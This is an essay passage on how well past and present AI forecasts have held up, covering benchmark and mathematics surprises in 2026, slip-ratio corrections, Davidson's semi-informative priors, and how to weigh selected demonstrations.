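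This explanation rests on a few cases that were selected in different ways. People remember the forecasts about cars and radiologists because they failed, whereas the revenue questions were chosen before anyone knew the answers. The revenue errors are therefore better evidence of what forecasters usually get wrong. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or total employment by now, but that forecast gets little attention.

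### The surprises of 2026

Todd scored his own forecasts and other people's in October 2026. As a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, he had predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

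The expert panel was still underestimating the pace of progress this spring. One of its questions concerned a measure by the evaluation group METR, which times skilled people on software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 as 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

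No forecasts did worse than those about mathematics. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. In 2016, researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals by 2066. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve something like a Millennium problem. OpenAI's agents solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after that forecast. The error was −28 years, nearly as large as Simon's +30 for chess but in the opposite direction. By November, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) also listed the Riemann hypothesis as solved.

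Mathematicians were surprised too, so the forecasters' ignorance of mathematics can't fully explain this. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October "was complete science fiction". Todd had given only a 7 percent chance of a Millennium Prize problem being solved by the end of 2027. He had reasonably but wrongly expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

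Todd's other explanation is that progress had sped up in 2024 and he was unsure whether that would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is sensible when a fast trend might be temporary, but it will underestimate progress for as long as the trend continues.

Distrust of publicity made some forecasts worse. In January 2025 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said his company was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within 12 to 18 months. Members of the expert panel who gave such a result a high probability often cited his statement, while those who gave it a low probability mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as company publicity. Hassabis was wrong about which company would solve one first, but his timing was off by only about two months.

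Other company leaders have done less well. AI Forecast Ledger, which tracks the loudest public predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and counted four as missed. One was Hinton's, and the other three were that by 2025 AI would write 90 percent of code, be smarter than any human, and join the workforce as agents. The one correct forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Loud predictions tend to be overconfident, so this score is weak evidence about company leaders in general. Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18.

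Forecasts made since 2015 have erred in both directions, which is hard to explain by hype alone. People selling cars or AI models tended to give dates that were too early, as the history of promises to funders would suggest. Over the same years, researchers and superforecasters with nothing to sell gave dates that were too late, sometimes by decades. Both groups were reading the same headlines about AI, so if hype had pushed everyone in one direction, their errors should at least have leaned the same way.

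Skeptics also changed their standards. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and his most skeptical colleagues would have named AI solving Millennium problems as a reason to panic. He complains that people now say nobody ever denied it would happen, and pick a new threshold. Early optimists similarly repeated their predictions without the deadlines.

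### Dates that are still open

The forecasts of human-level machines are all unresolved, and they now differ more than the short-range forecasts ever did. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel began in June 2025, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its members spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey. In the spring of 2026, its experts gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals on nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. The panel gave these dates before the mathematics results of the fall.

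At the other extreme, the investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report ends this year's list of predictions with "AGI 2027". The report usefully grades its past predictions, and counted two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report does not define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone will grade this prediction.

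In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind mainly because AI improved so fast in fields where a computer can check the answer.

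Inferring progress in AI research from progress in mathematics is the kind of reasoning that went wrong in the 1950s, but Patel has evidence beyond the analogy. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for most of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded by moving their forecasts for a fully automated AI researcher to 2027. METR's estimate is rough, since it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and a temporary speedup would look the same as the start of a lasting one. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintains that models are less productive at work because they learn poorly, which fits their failure to meet an employee's standard in Epoch AI's test.

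In a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, published by Patel (2026) as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's view counts as cautious in late 2026, but his median date for full automation is 2040, seven years earlier than the date for "every task" in the 2023 survey.

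Erdil also made predictions for 2027 that will be easier to check. He expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The researchers of 2016 expected AI to fold laundry by about 2021 and to prove publishable theorems 45 years later.

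## How far a present forecast should be corrected

Suppose someone announces in December 2026 that a machine will be able to do a certain job by December 2030. A reader who knows how earlier forecasts failed could lengthen the four-year forecast, count the years in which researchers have already tried and failed, examine the demonstration behind the announcement more closely, or adjust for who is making it. These corrections can give answers decades apart, and good evidence supports only some of them.

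### Multiplying the wait

The quickest correction is to multiply the predicted wait by the ratio of actual to predicted time in earlier forecasts. A ratio of 2 turns a four-year wait into eight years and moves the date from December 2030 to December 2034. But the ratio varies among earlier forecasts, so the corrected date depends on which ratio is used.

| Where the ratio comes from | Slip ratio | Four years become |
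|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon on computer chess, 1957 | 4 | 16 years |
| Median of five RAND automation forecasts, 1964 | At least 2.2 | At least 8.8 years |
| AI company leaders since early 2025, by Todd's rule that six months means six to 18 | 1 to 3 | 4 to 12 years |
| AI researchers on a major mathematical problem, December 2024 | 0.06 | 3 months |

Alexander judged the 2016 researcher survey "just right" overall, which suggests a ratio near 1 for its 32 tasks.

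A slip ratio from old forecasts applies to a new one only if the goals are similar and the definitions equally strict. RAND's experts predicted machine translation decades too early because nobody yet had the necessary ideas, so their ratio is a poor guide to a goal that needs only bigger computers. Whoever collected the old forecasts must also not have picked them because they failed, which rules out Simon's. The new forecaster must not have corrected for slippage already. If someone in 2026 privately expects a machine in 2028, but remembers the AI winter and says 2030 to be safe, they have doubled the wait, and a reader who doubles it again will get 2034.

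Doubling the predicted wait would have made the mathematics forecast much worse, because it would have moved the date from about 2054 to 2084, and the event happened in 2026.

This correction is better suited to forecasts of very fast progress, and one group has calculated the ratio for its own forecast. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with the results and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. That is a slip ratio of 1/0.65, or about 1.5. Applying it to the scenario puts the run-up to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. When Lifland and Kokotajlo also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, they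 got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The 65 percent was an average of very different errors. In the scenario, the best score on a test of real software problems rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The slip ratio ranged from 1.2 to 1.7, depending on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results.

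February's ratio also went out of date quickly. By July, with more data, the estimated pace was about 75 percent. Meanwhile, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. On this measure, progress was ahead of the scenario, so a reader still applying February's ratio would have corrected in the wrong direction. The November dates may slip too, but February's ratio is no longer a good reason to think so.

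### Counting years without success

A reader can also ignore the forecasters and count the years in which researchers tried and failed. Davidson (2021) did this for AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defining AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone isolated since 1956 who has heard only how much effort goes into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI.

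Davidson treated each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Call the chance that the first year succeeds *f*, as someone would have judged it before the work began. Every failed year is evidence that the problem is hard, so the estimated chance falls. After *n* failed years, in the version Davidson prefers, the chance for the next year is

1 / (n + 1/f)

and the chance of success at some point in the next *k* years is

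k / (n + 1/f + k − 1)

With *f* = 1/100 and 70 failed years since 1956, the chance for next year is 1/170, or about 0.6 percent. Over the next ten years it is 10/179, or about 5.6 percent.

| First-year chance *f* | Next year, counting from 1956 | Next ten years, counting from 1956 | Next ten years, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.4% | 12.3% | 27.0% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
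| 1/300 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/1000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The first row is Laplace's rule of succession, which Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Davidson rejected it for AGI because it implies a 91 percent chance of success in the first ten years of effort. He favored values of *f* from 1/1000 to 1/100, and the ten-year answer varies by a factor of six across that range. The start date matters much less. Some people would count only from about 2000, when computers roughly as powerful as the brain became affordable, which raises the answer for *f* = 1/100 from 5.6 to 7.4 percent.

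An *f* of 1/100 means an even chance of success within about a century. I. J. Good was slightly more confident in his hundred-year forecast of 1959. Davidson looked for guidance in other ambitious projects, including 11 scientific and technological efforts with a median completion time of 75 years, but he considered all such comparisons fairly weak.

The forecast also depends on what counts as a trial. If a trial is a percentage increase in research effort or computing power, recent years contain many trials because both have grown rapidly. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4 percent when he counted years, 8 percent when he counted researchers' work and 15 percent when he counted computing power. His overall estimate was 8 percent, and other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1 to 18 percent.

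The formula implies that the long wait for AGI should count little against it. With *f* = 1/100, seventy years of failure reduce the yearly chance only from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. With *f* = 1/1000, they hardly change the yearly chance. Anyone who gets a very low answer must have believed from the start that AGI would probably take centuries. The failed forecasts do not enter the calculation, so seventy years without success count the same whether experts promised success every year or made no forecasts.

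A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the method, called the method useless because research has no clear "first trial" to which anyone could give a sensible probability. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection by also trying models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, the yearly chances in these models were within a factor of two of those from his formula, because someone in isolation cannot tell how many steps remain. This defends the formula well but doesn't support any particular value of *f*, which Davidson agrees is highly subjective.

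A bigger limitation is that he deliberately left out how close current systems are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near it. By late 2026 the omission probably makes them too low. Suppose today's AI capabilities are ten times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as if it is further off. The odds of 10 to 169 then become 100 to 169, and the chance of AGI within ten years rises from 5.6 to 37 percent. If they are only three times as likely, the chance is still 15 percent. Both factors are guesses, but a reader who knows what current models can do has no reason to leave that evidence out.

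Forecasts from current systems also have uncertain inputs. On METR's measure of software task length, the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached about three hours in the spring. If an automated coder must handle tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours, models need a little over nine more doublings. That would take about 3.1 years at four months per doubling, Kokotajlo's estimate in April, or 4.3 years at his earlier estimate of 5.5 months. He had also just cut the required task length from three years to one because a new model impressed him, and that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

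Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any does, and people disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up. The group now also extrapolates from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers.

### Weighing a demonstration

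The forecast for 2030 may rest on a demonstration. The demonstration's value as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the demonstration is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

Say a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a new robot can dependably empty a dishwasher. A robot with this ability succeeds in 90 percent of attempts, and one without it succeeds by chance in 10 percent. The company announces a single trial in advance, and the robot succeeds. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the odds become 9 to 4 and the probability rises to 69 percent.

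Suppose the company films 20 runs and releases only the best. A dependable robot is almost certain to succeed at least once. An undependable one fails all 20 times with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so it succeeds at least once 88 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.88, or about 1.14, which raises the probability that the robot is dependable from 20 percent to only 22 percent.

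| What viewers see | Chance of seeing it with the ability | Chance without it | Likelihood ratio | New probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial announced in advance | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| Best of 5 runs | Almost 100% | 41% | 2.4 | 38% |
| Best of 20 runs | Almost 100% | 88% | 1.14 | 22% |
| Equally likely to be one announced trial or the best of 20 | 95% | 49% | 1.9 | 33% |

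The last row describes the usual situation for someone watching a video online. Even if the viewer suspects with only 50 percent probability that the video was selected, it loses most of its value as evidence.

If the company published all 20 runs, they would be far better evidence than any single trial. Each success multiplies the odds by 9 and each failure divides them by 9, so 18 successes and two failures would leave almost no doubt. This assumes the runs are independent, because 20 repeats of one rehearsed sequence would mostly show that the robot can do that sequence.

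The setting can mislead as much as the selection. Brooks complains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the "homes" in humanoid robot videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. If a robot that could cope with a real home would succeed on such a set 90 percent of the time, and one that could not would still succeed 80 percent of the time, then success even in an honest, announced trial would have a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1.

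Brooks also treats the lack of a demonstration as evidence. In 2018 he predicted that no robot in service before 2028 would carry a package from a van to just inside a front door. In July 2026, 18 months early, he declared the prediction correct because nobody had plausibly demonstrated such a robot. This is sensible, since a robot due to enter service within 18 months would very probably have already worked in front of outsiders. He applied the same reasoning to robots that help elderly people wash or get out of bed.

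Selective reporting matters less when one success is enough to support the claim. OpenAI's agents' proof about fluid flow is no less correct because of the attempts they abandoned. But estimating how likely the agents are to solve the next problem requires knowing how many times they failed.

### Who is speaking, and about what

A reader can also correct a forecast according to its source and subject. The evidence for such corrections varies a lot.

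| Forecast | Correction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A company's date for its own product | Later, up to three times the wait | Moderate. Todd scored recent statements by AI company leaders, but the best-known cases about cars and robots are famous because they failed. |
| A researcher's public date for human-level machines | Up to about ten years later, to match anonymous colleagues | Weak. Only about half of the surveys showed a gap, and nobody knows which group is right. |
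| Benchmark scores | Higher | Good. In most contests since 2021, forecasters guessed too low. |
| AI companies' revenue | Higher | Moderate. Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were too low. |
| Machines replacing a whole occupation | Later | Weak. It comes from a few famous cases. |

Readers can correct for a forecaster's interests without ignoring the forecast. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the advance in mathematics, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". A reader who tripled the time predicted by everyone with money in AI would have expected the advance too late, but would have been much less wrong than Marcus.

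Finding the cause of an error is better still than shifting every date in one direction. Todd traced his low benchmark forecasts partly to thinking in percentage points. Scores had tended to double, so going from 2 to 4 percent was as big a step as going from 10 to 20, but he had treated it more like going from 10 to 12. He reports that his forecasts were more accurate after he fixed this. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' yearly revenue rate at the end of 2026 may even have been too high.

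The direction of a forecaster's revisions is another clue. People who use evidence well should not be able to predict which way they will next change their minds. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how expected dates for AGI became much earlier in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, and then in the second half of the year became later than they had been before those models. Such swings suggest overreaction to news. When revisions keep going the same way, forecasters are probably reacting too slowly. Good's date for a thinking machine had moved much later by 1970, so a reader at that time could reasonably have moved it later still.

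### The case for a discount

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made one of the best-known recent arguments from history in a 2021 paper. She attributed AI's repeated swings between optimism and disappointment partly to mistaken ideas about intelligence, starting with the first-step fallacy, the assumption that progress on a narrow task is a step toward general intelligence. She cited self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as promises that had proved harder to fulfill than expected. Conversation was a poor example, because ChatGPT appeared the next year.

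Her more general point has held up better. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she still argues that AI does not think or reason as people do, and discusses better ways to measure what it can do. The gap between models' benchmark scores and their performance on Epoch AI's own work supports her point about measurement. Her argument justifies giving an impressive test score a lower likelihood ratio, but not adding any particular number of years to a forecast.

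On January 1, 2018, Brooks published predictions with dates for self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had held up pretty well and that he had been "a little too optimistic", although many readers had thought him very pessimistic. He had expected researchers to agree on AI's next big idea between 2023 and 2027. They did so in 2023, but he admits he had no idea it would be language models.

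Brooks's record is good evidence that companies' dates for robots and driverless cars were too early. It is weaker evidence that his own dates are accurate, because most of them say "no earlier than" a certain year, and such a prediction can't be wrong if the event never happens. Brooks now thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, yet he expects to mark them "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036.

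Only the early arrival of a technology can count against these predictions, and whether it has arrived depends a lot on definitions. Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pickup and drop-off point before 2032. Many Waymo passengers would say they already have such a service. Brooks still lists the prediction as open. He points out that Waymo's remote staff give instructions to cars that can't handle a situation, and that gig workers shut doors that passengers have left open.

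In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that people confuse the speed of research with the speed of everything after it. He writes that software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass use, and that technologies that reshaped the economy took more than 50 years of continuous deployment. When a reader asked whether these times were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake in all his examples.

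Some of the evidence is against that assertion about AI, though. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue passed $100 billion less than four years after ChatGPT's release. The evidence fits Brooks's longest timescale better, since AI has not yet had a large effect on economic growth or total employment.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful version of this argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades. Researchers have to invent methods, companies have to turn them into products, and organizations have to change how they work, and these steps happen at different speeds. Narayanan and Kapoor described this timeline as the median outcome but gave no probabilities.

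Their latest statements allow for rapid progress in the technology itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example because AI starts to improve itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organizations will be the main constraint. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still take years.

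Obstacles to deployment are a reason to move deployment forecasts later, but not to change capability forecasts. People who expect superintelligence reply that it would overcome these obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues answer that this view often ignores the organizations and rules that any technology has to work through, though they also want to reform those institutions to speed up drug testing, for example.

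### The case against one

In 2016 Muehlhauser examined the view that current AI forecasts are probably too optimistic because AI has been repeatedly overhyped. He thought only the wave of hype that ended around 1973 was about human-level machines. He also suspected that early skeptics had less reason than optimists to publish their expectations.

If Muehlhauser is right, history contains one failed wave of forecasts about general ability. One case proves that famous experts can be badly wrong together, but it is far too few to estimate how often that happens. A skeptic can reply that the mistake went well beyond a few famous experts, since most of the computer scientists in the anonymous 1972 survey also expected human-level machines too early. Muehlhauser's findings weaken the case for discounting present forecasts, but they give little reason to trust a forecast of an early date.

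AI Impacts rejected Armstrong and Sotala's argument that new forecasts repeat old mistakes, but it still saw a problem in how similar older and newer predictions are. If people predict similar waits decade after decade, that is some evidence that they are not using information about the world, which has changed in the meantime. A forecaster who accepts this should give a wider range of dates, with more probability on both early and late ones. Moving the whole forecast later would require another reason.

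Todd thinks readers should worry more about underestimation. In October 2026 he wrote that many people had accused him of buying into company hype in his March 2025 article, which argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. When he reread it, he concluded that he had underestimated the rate of progress. He has strong evidence of this for mathematics and benchmarks over 18 months, but it cannot establish whether forecasts place AGI itself too late.

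In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct and predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. Under Davidson's formula with *f* = 1/100, a forecast of no AGI in the next year has a 99.4 percent chance of being correct, so a long run of such successes would reveal little about when AGI will arrive. Marcus made a stronger point when he noted that AI agents had not become reliable in 2025 despite the publicity.

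By late 2026 the sharpest disagreement is about whether AI can speed up its own development. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, where models have improved rapidly, and open-ended work. In their first tests, leading AI agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers firmly rejected them. Lifland and colleagues rely on METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress. Both findings could be right, because a model can save human researchers a lot of time even if it can't write a good paper alone. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly with newer models. If reviewers began accepting the agents' papers, that would be a better reason to change a forecast than any slip ratio from the 1960s.
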